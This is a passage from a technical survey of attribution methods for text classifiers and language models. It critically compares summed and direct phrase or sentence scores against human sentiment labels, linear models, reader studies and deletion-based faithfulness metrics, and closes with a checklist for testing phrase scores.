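$$I(Y;\, c_g \mid C_{-g}) \;\ge\; I(Y;\, c_i \mid C_{-i})$$

Here $C_{-g}$ is the prompt without the group and $C_{-i}$ is the prompt without the unit $c_i$. They prove the inequality assuming that the other members of the group add no information once $c_i$ is known, and write that it may fail otherwise.

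It needs no such condition. If we reveal the group's members one at a time, leaving $c_i$ until last, each step adds zero or more information, and the last step adds exactly the single-unit score of $c_i$. The total therefore can't be smaller than that score.

Sengupta and colleagues also conclude that the two scores are equal under their condition. Exact duplicates are a counterexample, because they satisfy the condition but score zero separately and more than zero as a group. A group's score can therefore exceed its members' scores by any amount, so low scores for individual passages are no evidence that the group is unimportant.

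The group has to include every copy. If a third copy remains in the rest of the prompt, the first two score zero even as a pair. The scores are also estimated averages over many prompts, so they don't directly give the effect of a passage in one particular prompt.

The experiments give only weak support for preferring this score to simple deletion. The two methods had identical average results in a test with GPT-2, an early language model, on prompts with overlapping passages. In another case, deletion gave the user's question 92% of the credit and the information-based score gave it almost none. The 92% correctly measures the effect of removing the question, but Sengupta and colleagues consider it misleading because the model can't answer without a question, whatever the evidence. An analyst who wants to compare only the passages can keep the question fixed.

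The four-run check can find repeated passages in a single prompt if the question stays in every run. For 20 passages this takes 42 runs, including one with all the passages and one with none. A passage that has a large effect as the only passage but almost none when deleted probably repeats something elsewhere in the prompt. The analyst can then look for passages with the same content and delete them together.

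This check will miss a passage that repeats what the model learned in training. The model may give the same answer without any passages, so deleting every copy has no effect. A score of zero is then correct, even if the passage states the answer word for word, because the answer didn't depend on the passage.

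## Checking phrase scores against human labels and simpler models

The four-run check compares a phrase score with the model's own output. Researchers who tested phrase scores on LSTMs and BERT between 2018 and 2020 more often compared them with something outside the model, such as the sentiment people see in the phrase, the weights of a simpler classifier, or readers' opinions of the explanation. Much of the published argument for using direct phrase scores instead of sums relies on these tests.

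### A label for every phrase in the tree

The Stanford Sentiment Treebank has 8,544 film-review sentences for training, 1,101 for validation and 2,210 for testing. Each sentence has a parse tree that splits it into two parts, then keeps splitting those parts until only single words are left. People rated the sentiment of every part. Researchers use the ratings either as five classes, from very negative to very positive, or as points on a continuous scale.

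The tree for "not very good" contains "very good" but not "not very". A 20-word sentence has 190 possible phrases of two or more words, counting the sentence itself, but only 19 of them are rated.

The ratings don't depend on the rest of the sentence, as Arras and colleagues point out, so they are closest in meaning to the stand-alone effect. In the worked example "not very good", the phrase "very good" had a stand-alone effect of 3.0 and a deletion effect of −0.6. People would rate "very good" as positive, but a method that measured the deletion effect perfectly would give it a negative score.

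A classifier can also learn the phrase ratings in training, which makes it easier for phrase scores to match them. Jin and colleagues trained only on whole sentences. According to the instructions in their code release, INK Lab @ USC's *hierarchical explanation neural sequence models* (2020), the usual training file for BERT includes the phrases, and users should remove them before evaluating explanations.

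### Phrases that oppose the whole review

Murdoch and colleagues used the treebank to test contextual decomposition, which scores a phrase directly by tracking its contribution to an LSTM's states. They searched for reviews containing a phrase that was one third to two thirds of the review's length and had the opposite label from the review. One such review begins "It's easy to love Robin Tunney" and ends by complaining about her choices.

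They expected a good method to score the positive phrases higher than the negative ones. They measured the separation with a one-sided Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic. For each threshold, it takes the share of positive phrases scoring above the threshold minus the share of negative phrases scoring above it, and it reports the largest difference. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0 means that no threshold favours the positive phrases.

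The table also gives the correlation between each method's word scores and the weights of a logistic regression, a linear model that ignores word order.

| Method | Phrase score | Separation of phrases | Correlation for words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contextual decomposition | Direct | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| Gradient times input | Summed | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| Leave one out | Direct | 0.58 | 0.51 |
| Integrated gradients | Summed | 0.33 | 0.72 |
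| Cell decomposition | Summed | 0 | 0.49 |

"Leave one out" is another name for occlusion, so its phrase score is the effect of deleting the phrase. The summed gradient scores separated the phrases slightly better than this direct measurement, so the results don't support a general rule that direct scores beat sums. A method's agreement with the linear model on single words was also a poor guide to how well its sums worked on phrases. Integrated gradients almost matched contextual decomposition on words but did far worse on phrases.

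The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of adding word scores, because the methods also differ in the output they explain. The gradient method explained a probability, leave-one-out explained a log-probability, and contextual decomposition explained the difference between two class scores. A cleaner test would compare contextual decomposition's phrase scores with the sums of its own word scores, but Murdoch and colleagues don't report one.

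Integrated gradients gave negative scores to 87% of the positive phrases. A threshold of zero would therefore put at most 13% of them on the correct side, so the separation at that threshold could be no more than 0.13. The reported separation of 0.33 must come from a threshold below zero. The method partly separated the two groups, but its scores for positive phrases were shifted downwards.

The researchers had trouble getting reasonable values from integrated gradients and consulted its creators. They settled on a row of full stops as the baseline input and divided the scores in each review by their standard deviation. Dividing by a positive number can't change a sign, so the rescaling didn't cause the 87%, but it does break completeness. If the word scores in a review add up to 3 and their standard deviation is 0.5, the rescaled scores add up to 6, while the change in the output is still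 3. The baseline may have contributed to the shift, because the original scores add up to the output on the review minus the output on the full stops. If the LSTM gave the full stops a positive score, every review's total would be lower by that score.

The researchers tested only positive phrases from negative reviews and negative phrases from positive reviews, so a method that divided each review's output evenly among its words would give nearly all the phrases the wrong sign. Murdoch and colleagues conclude that the older methods mix information about the whole document into the score of a phrase.

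That is a serious fault in a stand-alone score, but not necessarily in a deletion effect, because praise can make the complaint that follows it more damaging. In the earlier example "brilliant cast wasted", removing "brilliant cast" raised the logit for "positive", so the phrase's deletion effect was correctly negative.

A related test used short phrases from Yelp reviews, with a linear model in place of human labels. Murdoch and colleagues looked for strongly positive or negative phrases of up to five words containing a part with strongly opposite sentiment, such as "favorite" in "used to be my favorite". The linear model's weight for "favorite" was in the 93rd percentile, but the older methods scored it as neutral or highly negative. Across all the examples, only contextual decomposition clearly separated the positive parts from the negative ones. Integrated gradients gave unusable values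 for about 6% of these reviews, and the researchers excluded them.

### Negation

The treebank also includes ratings for both halves of a phrase like "isn't very interesting", so it provides test cases for negation. Murdoch and colleagues searched the training sentences for phrases of fewer than ten words that had a negation in the first two words and a positive or negative remainder. For each phrase, they subtracted the separate scores of the negation and the remainder from the score of the whole.

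With contextual decomposition, this difference clearly separated phrases like "isn't a bad film" from phrases like "isn't very interesting". The values for both groups were near the extremes of the range for all interactions in short phrases. With leave-one-out, the values for the two groups overlapped around zero.

When a phrase's score is the sum of its words' scores, subtracting the word scores from it always leaves zero, so the difference can't show negation. This is a limitation for a reader who wants to see how "not" and "interesting" combine, but it doesn't mean the phrase's total is wrong.

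Leave one out was at a disadvantage for a different reason. As in a hierarchy built from deletion effects, the subtraction reverses the sign of the interaction and brings in any interactions that the two parts share with words elsewhere in the sentence. Stand-alone effects would have measured only the interaction between the two parts, but the baselines did not include them.

If contextual decomposition describes the LSTM accurately, the separation between the two groups suggests that the LSTM had learned to handle negation. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo later measured how "not" acts on sentiment words in different networks, and their results make this more likely. Those results suggest that such a mechanism is common, but they aren't evidence that contextual decomposition measured its size correctly in this LSTM.

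### Correlation across all phrases

Jin and colleagues compared phrase scores with the human ratings for every phrase in the trees. They calculated the Pearson correlation, which is 1 when the scores rise in exact proportion to the ratings and 0 when there is no linear relationship.

| Method | What it measures | BERT | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling and occlusion | Average deletion effect over sampled contexts | 0.66 | 0.56 |
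| Sampling and contextual decomposition | A similar average, taken inside the network | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| GradSHAP | Word scores, probably summed | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| Direct Feed | Output on the phrase alone | 0.49 | 0.56 |
| Occlusion | Deletion effect | 0.41 | 0.49 |
| Agglomerative contextual decomposition | The phrase's part of the network's states | 0.37 | 0.19 |
| Contextual decomposition | The phrase's part of the network's states | 0.31 | 0.47 |

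GradSHAP scores individual words by combining integrated gradients with Shapley values. Jin and colleagues don't say how they turned the word scores into phrase scores, and the folder of explanation algorithms in their code release contains only contextual decomposition and the two sampling methods. They probably added the word scores, since they cite GradSHAP's source as an example of additive methods. If so, on BERT the sums matched the human ratings better than four of the direct phrase scores did, with almost twice the correlation of contextual decomposition. On the LSTM, the sums still did better than contextual decomposition but slightly worse than Direct Feed.

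This result can be consistent with the 2018 tests because those used phrases chosen for their opposing sentiment. Most phrases in a parse tree contain no negation or contrast, and a sum can be nearly right for these. Suppose 1,000 phrases are rated +1 or −1 in equal numbers, and a method reproduces every rating except those of 50 negated phrases, 25 from each group, for which it gets the sign wrong. Its scores still have a correlation of 0.90 with the ratings. A high correlation over all phrases is therefore weak evidence that summing works for the phrases where it is most likely to fail.

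The table gives a stronger reason not to treat these correlations as evidence of faithfulness. Two of its rows measure the model's behaviour directly, and on BERT both match the ratings less well than GradSHAP does. Direct Feed differs from the stand-alone effect only by a constant, which doesn't affect a correlation, and Occlusion is the effect of deleting the phrase and putting padding in its place. A method that estimated either effect exactly would have a correlation of 0.49 or 0.41.

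BERT classified sentences more accurately than the LSTM (92% versus 82%), but its output on isolated phrases matched human ratings less well. High accuracy on sentences therefore doesn't guarantee that a model scores phrases as people do.

The LSTM that Jin and colleagues trained on reversed word labels is another example. Direct Feed's correlation with the phrase ratings fell to 0.09 on that model, although the method was exactly as faithful as before. The correlations for both sampling methods stayed above 0.55.

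Sampling and occlusion is arguably still the best measure of a phrase's usual sentiment, which is what the ratings express. Its lead on BERT is large, though Jin and colleagues also used these correlations to examine how many samples and neighbouring words the method needs.

### Comparison with a linear model

For single words, both groups of researchers judged the scores against the weights of a linear model. Murdoch and colleagues argue that people generally trust these weights as explanations when the linear model is accurate enough. Their linear model reached 83.2% accuracy on the treebank, compared with 87.2% for the LSTM. On Yelp, the linear model had an error rate of 5.7% and the LSTM 4.6%.

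The LSTM and the linear model can have similar accuracy but use words in different ways. Any such difference lowers the correlation, even if the scores describe the LSTM perfectly. Arras and colleagues call the comparison inadequate because the linear model ignores word order and context, which an LSTM can use.

The comparison is more reasonable for models that make little use of word order. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo's GRU could classify most Yelp reviews with their words shuffled, so a word's weight in a linear model may be a fair guide to its usual effect in that GRU. But the phrases whose sums need checking are mostly those where order and context matter.

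The ranking of methods also changes with the task. In Jin and colleagues' tests on BERT, the correlation for words on the treebank was 0.51 for GradSHAP and 0.22 for occlusion. On TACRED, where the model identifies the relationship between two people or organisations, it was 0.30 for GradSHAP and 0.76 for occlusion.

### Positive and negative words in the same text

Du and colleagues ran a simpler test of word sentiment on REAT, which scores each word by the evidence from it that remains after a recurrent network's later forgetting. They used published lists of positive and negative words to find texts containing both, such as "It is ridiculous, of course but it is also refreshing". A method passed a text if it gave the positive word a higher score towards the positive class than it gave the negative word. The table shows the percentage of texts each method passed, for 78 treebank texts and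 99 Yelp texts. BiGRU is a GRU that reads in both directions.

| Method | Treebank: GRU | LSTM | BiGRU | Yelp: GRU | LSTM | BiGRU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REAT | 85.9 | 89.7 | 88.5 | 87.9 | 83.8 | 92.9 |
| NaiveREAT | 79.5 | 87.2 | 92.3 | 55.6 | 83.8 | 86.9 |
| LIME | 73.1 | 80.8 | 73.1 | 74.7 | 77.8 | 80.8 |
| Gradient times input | 84.6 | 80.8 | 85.9 | 84.8 | 82.8 | 90.9 |
| Integrated gradients | 44.9 | 52.6 | 42.3 | 58.6 | 42.4 | 33.3 |
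| Gradient length | 41.0 | 42.3 | 26.9 | 57.6 | 44.4 | 38.4 |

REAT came first in four of the six columns and tied for first in another. Some of its leads are tiny. On the treebank GRU, for example, it passed on 67 texts and gradient times input passed on 66. Accounting for forgetting helped most clearly on the Yelp GRU, where REAT passed on 87.9% of texts and NaiveREAT, which ignores forgetting, passed on 55.6%.

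The gradient-length method can't give a negative score, so it can't show that a word counts against the positive class. Du and colleagues describe their version of integrated gradients as a combination of these gradients. If they also took lengths there, that would explain why integrated gradients did no better than guessing, and the result would be weak evidence about the usual signed version.

The test only checks that word scores are in the right order. Scores of +3 for "refreshing" and −0.1 for "ridiculous" pass, and so do +0.1 and −3, but the first pair adds up to 2.9 and the second to −2.9. Passing the test is therefore no evidence that a summed phrase score has the right size or sign.

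Checking phrase scores against human labels also assumes that the model has learned what the words mean. One of Du and colleagues' LSTMs classified a sentence praising an actor as "talented and terribly charismatic" as negative, with 99.97% confidence. REAT scored "terribly" as the strongest evidence for that label. Du and colleagues found that the model consistently treated "terribly" as negative, much like "terrible". A score that matched the human reading of "terribly charismatic" would have hidden the cause of the error. They call their measure "interpretability" and test faithfulness separately.

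### Asking readers to judge explanations

Singh and colleagues gave two tasks to eleven graduate students, all with some training in machine learning. The tasks compared agglomerative contextual decomposition, which displays phrases in a hierarchy, with plain contextual decomposition, integrated gradients and occlusion.

In one task, students had to identify the more accurate of two models from their explanations. The researchers made the weaker model by shuffling 25% of the LSTM's weights, which lowered its accuracy from 85.8% to 79.8%. Each question showed two sentences, one that only the first model classified correctly and one that only the second did, so students couldn't just choose the model that got the answer right. On text, students did better than guessing only with the two contextual decomposition methods, plain and hierarchical. The hierarchical version was significantly better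 than integrated gradients and occlusion, but not significantly better than the plain version.

This task has a correct answer, so it is more informative than a question about preferences. Success requires the scores to reflect some real difference between the models, because a method that produced equally sensible explanations for any model would not help anyone distinguish the two. The scores could still be wrong for many individual phrases. Each student answered three questions per method, so the result on text is based on 33 answers per method.

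In the other task, students ranked the four explanations of a prediction by how much each made them trust the model. On text, they ranked the hierarchy significantly higher than every other method. But the researchers showed only correct predictions, so the ranking doesn't show whether an explanation would also persuade people to trust a wrong prediction. *Interpreting and improving deep-learning models with reality checks* (2021) presents the human experiment as a check that the method helps users judge a model's accuracy, but only the first task supports this.

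Jin and colleagues repeated the trust ranking with explanations of BERT's predictions, displayed on the parse tree. Sampling and occlusion ranked significantly higher than GradSHAP (p < 0.001) and agglomerative contextual decomposition (p < 0.05). Its lead over GradSHAP was at least as clear as its lead over the agglomerative method, although GradSHAP had matched the phrase ratings much better than the agglomerative method had (0.60 against 0.37). Methods can therefore rank differently on readers' trust than on agreement with phrase ratings, even though both concern plausibility. One possible reason is that GradSHAP's phrase scores are sums, so its tree shows nothing new when two phrases join.

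Hierarchical explanations also did well in *Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification via Feature Interaction Detection* (2020), which introduced the top-down method HEDGE. The paper used human evaluation and automatic tests on LSTM, convolutional and BERT classifiers, and reported that HEDGE's explanations were more faithful and easier to understand than those of competing methods.

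The results of a larger study favoured additive explanations. In *Considerations When Learning Additive Explanations for Black-Box Models*, Tan, Hooker and colleagues (2018) recruited 50 people, either doctoral students in technical subjects or graduates who had taken a machine learning course. The model being explained predicted demand for rental bikes from features such as the hour and the temperature. Each participant saw an additive explanation with one graph for each feature's contribution, a decision tree (which can represent interactions), a linear model or a list of rules.

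| Task | Additive, 5 features | Tree, depth 4 | Additive, 2 features | Tree, depth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked the top two features correctly | 75% | 58% | 100% | 86% |
| Calculated the effect of a change in temperature | 33% | 25% | 14% | 100% |
| Found an error in the data | 33% | 8% | – | – |
| Average time in minutes | 11.7 | 17.5 | 7.2 | 6.2 |

With five features, participants did better on every task and finished sooner when they used the additive explanation. With two features, everyone who used the small tree could calculate the effect of a temperature change, but only 14% could with the additive graphs. This task is the most like finding a deletion effect, because it asks how the output changes when part of the input changes. However, only 14 people took part in the two-feature comparison.

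The study also looked at a model's general behaviour on tables of numbers, not phrases in a particular text. A decision tree is hard to read for reasons unrelated to interactions, so additive graphs with a few interaction terms would be a fairer comparison for phrase scores. Tan and colleagues built such an explanation, and it reduced the error in reproducing the model from 0.98 to 0.60, but they didn't test it on people.

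### When a label can test faithfulness

Arras and colleagues warn that comparing phrase scores with human phrase labels "might be misleading", because the labels ignore the sentence context. This objection is decisive when the scores are meant to capture a deletion effect or a fair share of the output, since both depend on the surrounding words. It is much weaker for a stand-alone effect, or for the context-independent score that Jin and colleagues want, since these should also ignore the context.

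Even then, the label reflects how people understand the phrase, and the model may classify it differently. The LSTM that Arras and colleagues studied classified "neither a must-see film" as negative but "never a must-see film" as very positive. People would rate both as negative. A faithful score for the second phrase would be positive, so any of the label tests would count it as an error. This LSTM chose the correct class out of five for only 46.3% of full sentences, so such disagreements are probably not rare.

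A human label is evidence of faithfulness only when the model treats the phrase as people do. To find such phrases, an analyst can run the model on each phrase alone and keep those where the output agrees with the label. Arras and colleagues similarly chose their examples of "not good" by the model's predicted class. If an attribution method gives one of the kept phrases the opposite sign, it has misrepresented the phrase's stand-alone effect.

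An analyst who has already run the model on a phrase needs only one more run, on the baseline input, to find the phrase's stand-alone effect. The analyst can then compare the phrase score with that effect directly, without using the human label as a standard. This also allows tests on phrases like "never a must-see film", where the model's prediction differs from the human label. These are the most useful test cases because a method can't get them right just by giving scores that seem plausible to people.

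Labels are still useful for choosing what to test. The treebank makes it easy to find negated phrases and long passages whose sentiment opposes the rest of a review, which an average over all phrases would hide. Training a classifier on the phrase labels would also make it score phrases more as people do, so the labels would be a better guide to the phrases' stand-alone effects in that classifier. Jin and colleagues left the phrases out of training so they could use the labels for evaluation. Their correlations therefore depend on both the quality of the explanation method and how closely the model's treatment of phrases matches people's.

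## Checking sentence scores by removing text

To test faithfulness without human labels, researchers can delete text and watch the model's output. They score every sentence, delete the one with the highest score, and record how far the probability of the predicted class falls. Du and colleagues average this fall over $N$ texts:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl[y(x^{(i)}) - y(x^{(i)} \setminus A_i)\bigr]$$

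Here $y$ is the probability and $A_i$ is the top-scoring sentence of text $i$. Each term is the deletion effect of the sentence that the method picked, so a higher average means the picked sentences had more influence on the model's output.

### REAT's test on "but" sentences

Du and colleagues used this test to compare five other methods with REAT, which scores words by the evidence that remains after a recurrent network's later forgetting. They found 142 texts in the film-review treebank that consist of two parts joined by "but", and deleted the higher-scoring part of each.

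| Method | GRU | LSTM | BiGRU |
|---|---|---|---|
| REAT | 0.311 | 0.318 | 0.196 |
| Gradient times input | 0.301 | 0.199 | 0.178 |
| Gradient length | 0.272 | 0.243 | 0.068 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.255 | 0.253 | 0.113 |
| NaiveREAT | 0.213 | 0.207 | 0.114 |
| LIME | 0.209 | 0.188 | 0.092 |

REAT came first on all three networks, but two of its leads are small. On the GRU it beat gradient times input by an average of 0.010 per text, or 1.4 in total over the 142 texts. Two methods' results for a single text can differ by at most 1, so as few as two texts could account for this lead. The BiGRU lead could come from as few as three texts, while the LSTM lead requires at least ten. Du and colleagues don't report a significance test.

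The paper also omits the obvious baseline of always deleting the second part. English writers tend to put their verdict after "but", and a network that reads from left to right has had fewer steps in which to lose information from the second part. This rule might therefore do well without using any information about the network. Scores that give everything to the last word, as in the "brilliant cast wasted" example, would also select the second part whenever the predicted class has a positive logit. The paper doesn't report the result of a random choice either, or the best possible result, which takes only two deletions per text to find. Without these comparisons, it is hard to say whether 0.311 is close to the best possible result or only slightly better than a guess based on position.

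A smaller uncertainty is that Du and colleagues don't say whether the 142 texts came from the training set or the test set. This could matter because all three networks classified every training text correctly but fewer than 82% of the test texts, and a network may treat a memorised review differently from a new one.

### Whether adding made the baselines worse

Du and colleagues argue that this result occurs because the baselines' word scores are not faithful enough, and adding them up accumulates their errors, which takes the sentence scores even further from the model's prediction.

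The experiment can't support this, because all six methods in the table, including REAT and NaiveREAT, score a sentence by adding up its word scores. The table therefore compares six sets of word scores. To test adding itself, the experiment would have to compare a method's sums with direct scores for the same sentences.

Independent errors mostly cancel when the scores keep their signs, so adding scores doesn't always make errors worse. Errors in the same direction do build up. The gradient-length method gives every word a positive score, so its sums tend to be higher for the longer part of a text, regardless of content. Yet it beat NaiveREAT and LIME on the GRU and the LSTM, although it had done worse than guessing at telling positive words from negative ones on the same networks.

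How could such a crude score do so well? Part of the answer is that a text with two parts makes the test easy. Call the parts $A$ and $B$, and suppose that deleting one leaves exactly the other. The difference between their deletion effects is

$$\bigl[f(AB) - f(B)\bigr] - \bigl[f(AB) - f(A)\bigr] = f(A) - f(B)$$

The deletion effects of the two parts differ by $f(A) - f(B)$, because the interaction between the parts cancels. Their stand-alone effects differ by the same amount, so the part with the larger deletion effect always has the larger stand-alone effect. A method can therefore pick the right part without any information about how the two parts interact, even though that interaction makes a summed score differ from the deletion effect.

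The test can miss errors in the sign and size of a score. In "brilliant cast wasted", REAT gives "brilliant cast" the wrong sign and "wasted" only half of its deletion effect. But it still correctly ranks "wasted" above "brilliant cast" for the class "negative", so the test penalises neither error. The naive scores and the all-to-the-last-word scores would give the same ranking.

### Why deletion is harder to interpret for short phrases

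Du and colleagues restricted the test to whole sentences and clauses. Deleting some irrelevant words or short phrases also caused large falls in probability, apparently because the remaining text was ungrammatical. A clause from either side of "but" is usually grammatical on its own, unlike a fragment such as "The movie does serve up lots of".

The fall still accurately measures how the model responds to the shorter text. It is misleading as a measure of how much the deleted words' meaning matters, because the model may be reacting to a kind of text it rarely or never saw in training.

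In *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026) set growing numbers of randomly chosen token vectors to zero in prompts for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. On average, this left the correct answer with about 14% of its original probability on short factual prompts, compared with 84% on film reviews. A large fall in probability after masking a token in a short prompt is therefore weak evidence that this token mattered more than the others.

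For their longer texts, Jantsch and colleagues masked tokens only inside the passage or review and left the rest of the prompt intact. A language model predicts the next token from the words just before it, and a broken sentence there can disturb the prediction by itself.

Another precaution is to keep the text the same length. *Beyond Uniform Credit* (2026) replaces each span of a model's written reasoning with the same number of padding tokens and measures the span's importance by the change in the log-probability of the correct answer. This takes 5 to 10 runs per response, compared with 200 to 500 for masking each token separately. The method then gives each token a weight based on its span's score, so it never has to add token scores. However, a row of padding tokens can itself be unfamiliar to the model.

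Averaging over plausible replacements, as Shilpika and colleagues do for single tokens, avoids that problem. Extending this approach to phrases requires sampling, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion two-token phrases.

### Controlling how much text remains

Some tests keep or remove tokens at random, with probabilities taken from the attribution scores. Two such metrics, Soft-NS and Soft-NC, first rescale the scores to between 0 and 1. Soft-NS keeps each token's vector with a probability equal to the token's score, sets the other vectors to zero, and measures how close the model's next-token probabilities stay to the original ones. Soft-NC instead removes each token with a probability equal to its score and measures how much the output changes.

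Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found that Soft-NS rewards methods that give high scores to everything, because they keep more of the text. Their correction raises every score to a power $\alpha$, chosen separately for each method and text so that the average score equals a target $\pi$:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

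For example, if four tokens have scores of 0.81, 0.16, 0.09 and 0.04, the test would keep 1.1 tokens on average. With $\alpha = \tfrac12$, the scores become 0.9, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, and the test keeps an average of 1.8 tokens, or 45% of the text. Huang and Chan repeat the test for values of $\pi$ from 0.05 to 0.95 and report the area under the curve.

The table shows Huang and Chan's results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on film reviews. Higher scores are better on both metrics, but the scales differ. Grad-ELLM is Huang and Chan's own method, and Value Zeroing measures the effect of setting a token's internal vector to zero.

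| Scores | Words kept | Original Soft-NS | Controlled Soft-NS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 80 | 0.132 | 0.551 |
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 | 0.590 |
| Integrated gradients | 18 | 0.089 | 0.585 |
| Attention weights | 17 | 0.052 | 0.603 |
| Value Zeroing | 8 | 0.032 | 0.592 |

Random scores beat every method except Grad-ELLM under the original metric, but came last when the amount of text was controlled. The corrected Soft-NC separates the methods less well. Averaged over five datasets, random scores got 0.779 on Llama, slightly more than attention weights (0.768) and Value Zeroing (0.766). Huang and Chan report that methods outperform random scores only when $\pi$ is above about one half. They can't tell whether this is because the model needs the surrounding context or because the methods put their top tokens in the wrong order.

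The correction makes the comparison fairer, but it can't test a summed score because it can make equal sums unequal. Two tokens with scores of 0.25 have the same sum as one token with 0.5, but after the correction with $\alpha = \tfrac12$, the two add up to 1 and the single token gets 0.71. The scale from 0 to 1 also can't represent words that count against the output. The altered texts still contain zero vectors, which Huang and Chan acknowledge may be unlike natural text.

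### Infidelity

Infidelity is better suited to sums, because it compares them with measured changes. As Shilpika and colleagues explain it, the metric perturbs the input at random many times, predicts each change in the output from the attribution scores, and averages the squared errors. If each perturbation removes a set of words $S$ from the full text $F$, the formula is

$$\mathbb{E}_S\Bigl[\Bigl(\sum_{i \in S} R_i - \bigl(f(F) - f(F \setminus S)\bigr)\Bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

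This measure is the average squared deletion error, using the same deletion error as the theorems of You et al. A value of zero means the sum was exact for every set tested. Other values depend on the scale of the output and the strength of the perturbations, so they can be compared only within the same experiment.

The choice of sets matters a lot. The worked example "not very good" has six unbroken phrases, counting single words and the whole text.

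| Phrase | Deletion effect | Sum of Shapley values | Sum of occlusion scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| "not" | −4.1 | −2.3 | −4.1 |
| "very" | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| "good" | −0.6 | 0.7 | −0.6 |
| "not very" | −3.1 | −1.8 | −3.1 |
| "very good" | −0.6 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| "not very good" | −1.1 | −1.1 | −3.7 |

Over the three phrases longer than one word, Shapley values have a lower infidelity (1.6) than occlusion (2.6). Over all six phrases, occlusion has the lower infidelity (1.3, against 1.7 for Shapley values), because the other three phrases are single words, for which occlusion is exact by definition. A test of whether sums work for sentences should therefore remove sentences, since removing random sets of words can rank the methods differently.

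Shilpika and colleagues tested token scores on six small language models and seven prompts, using infidelity and three tests that remove or keep the top-ranked tokens. Their own method did about as well as the others or better in most cases. They did not report separate results for phrases or sentences.

### Results on large language models

Most recent evaluations remove or keep tokens in increasingly large groups, starting with the highest-scoring tokens. Removing a group measures its deletion effect, and keeping only that group measures its stand-alone effect once the model's output on the fully masked input is subtracted. Jantsch and colleagues ran both tests. In the table, "removed" is the probability after the top tokens are masked, so lower is better, and "kept" is the probability after everything else is masked, so higher is better. SQuAD is a set of questions about short passages.

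| Method | SQuAD: removed | SQuAD: kept | Film reviews: removed | Film reviews: kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer-wise Target Propagation | 17.7 | 92.5 | 69.3 | 99.5 |
| Mean attention | 17.1 | 89.5 | 79.9 | 91.4 |
| Integrated gradients | 17.9 | 79.5 | 81.3 | 92.4 |
| Gradient times input | 34.1 | 63.2 | 82.7 | 84.3 |
| Random | 50.6 | 52.4 | 84.4 | 85.9 |

The methods differ clearly from random on SQuAD, where a short span usually holds the answer. In film reviews, the evidence is more spread out, and gradient times input is hardly better than random.

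Layer-wise Target Propagation, the paper's own method, did best overall, but its token scores don't sum closely to the logit. On 200 factual prompts, the normalised gap between the sum and the logit was 0.73, compared with 1.01 for gradient times input and 6.59 for plain gradients. Apparently a method can rank tokens very well even when its scores sum to a total far from the model's output.

*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, which introduced CAGE, tests sentence scores by masking sentences one after another in order of their scores. It measures the area under the falling probability curve, so lower is better. Some of its baselines average token scores from integrated gradients, while others mask each sentence and score it directly. Without CAGE's graph, direct scoring did better in seven of eight comparisons on Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models. On multi-step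 questions with Llama 3 8B, for example, direct scoring had an area of 0.341, compared with 0.474 for averaged token scores. The exception was arithmetic with the smallest Llama model, where direct scoring had an area of 0.289 and averaged token scores had 0.257.

This supports scoring sentences directly, but it doesn't isolate the effect of combining tokens. Integrated gradients and masking would differ even for single tokens, and the paper takes the mean instead of the sum. The test also masks sentences the same way the direct method does, which gives that method an advantage.

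The case for adding up token scores is strongest for DeltaTrace. Liang and colleagues write that its scores keep their meaning when summed over sentences or passages. But a sentence's sum is only its share of the effect of masking all the source tokens together, which may differ from the effect of masking that sentence alone.

The DeltaTrace experiments come close to testing the sums. They use a metric called MAS, which masks tokens in 20 steps, highest scores first, and compares the remaining share of the response score with the remaining share of positive attribution. DeltaTrace had the best result of seven methods on 11 of 13 tasks with Qwen3-8B. It did worse than FlashTrace, an earlier method, when the model had to retrieve eight items at once (0.605 compared with 0.427, where lower is better). However, MAS ignores negative scores and tests only one sequence of growing token groups, so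 the sum for any particular sentence could still be far off.

Liang and colleagues also ranked sentences by the sum of their positive token scores and checked whether the top sentences contained all the facts that annotators had marked as necessary. With Qwen3.5-9B, the top sentences contained all of these facts for 95.8% of 48 questions, compared with 58.3% for FlashTrace. These sums are useful for finding evidence, but agreement with annotators does little to show whether the sums are the right size.

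None of these studies compares the summed score of a sentence or phrase with the measured effect of deleting it. Much of the newest work instead treats the deletion effect as the correct answer and looks for ways to estimate it with less computation. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) trains a method, AT2, that uses the model's attention weights to predict the effect of removing tokens. *Jevidence* (2026) also learns from attention, but its training targets are the effects of deleting single document units. It reports that AT2 performed poorly on four models with the Gemma architecture. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) studies how few model calls are enough to approximate the deletion effects of all passages at once.

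### A check for your own phrases

Anyone who can run the model can make the missing comparison. It extends the four-run check by adding the summed score:

1. Choose the phrases before looking at their scores. Include some near a negation or a "but", and a few neutral phrases of the same length as controls.
2. Use the same output for every number. For a language model, this can be the log-probability of the original answer, as in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026).
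3. Replace missing text with the baseline input that the attribution method used. Then repeat the measurement with the text actually deleted, to see whether the result depends on the replacement.
4. Make the four runs for each phrase. All the phrases share the runs on the full text and the baseline, so ten phrases take 22 runs.
5. Subtract both measured effects from the summed score, and keep the signs.

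The result for "brilliant cast wasted", with REAT's scores for the class "positive", looks like this.

| Phrase | Sum | Deletion effect | Stand-alone effect | Sum minus deletion | Sum minus stand-alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "brilliant cast" | 0.19 | −0.21 | 0.77 | 0.40 | −0.58 |
| "wasted" | −0.60 | −1.18 | −0.20 | 0.58 | −0.40 |
| Whole review | −0.41 | −0.41 | −0.41 | 0 | 0 |

The last row is a test of completeness, and the zeros there did not prevent large gaps in the other two rows.

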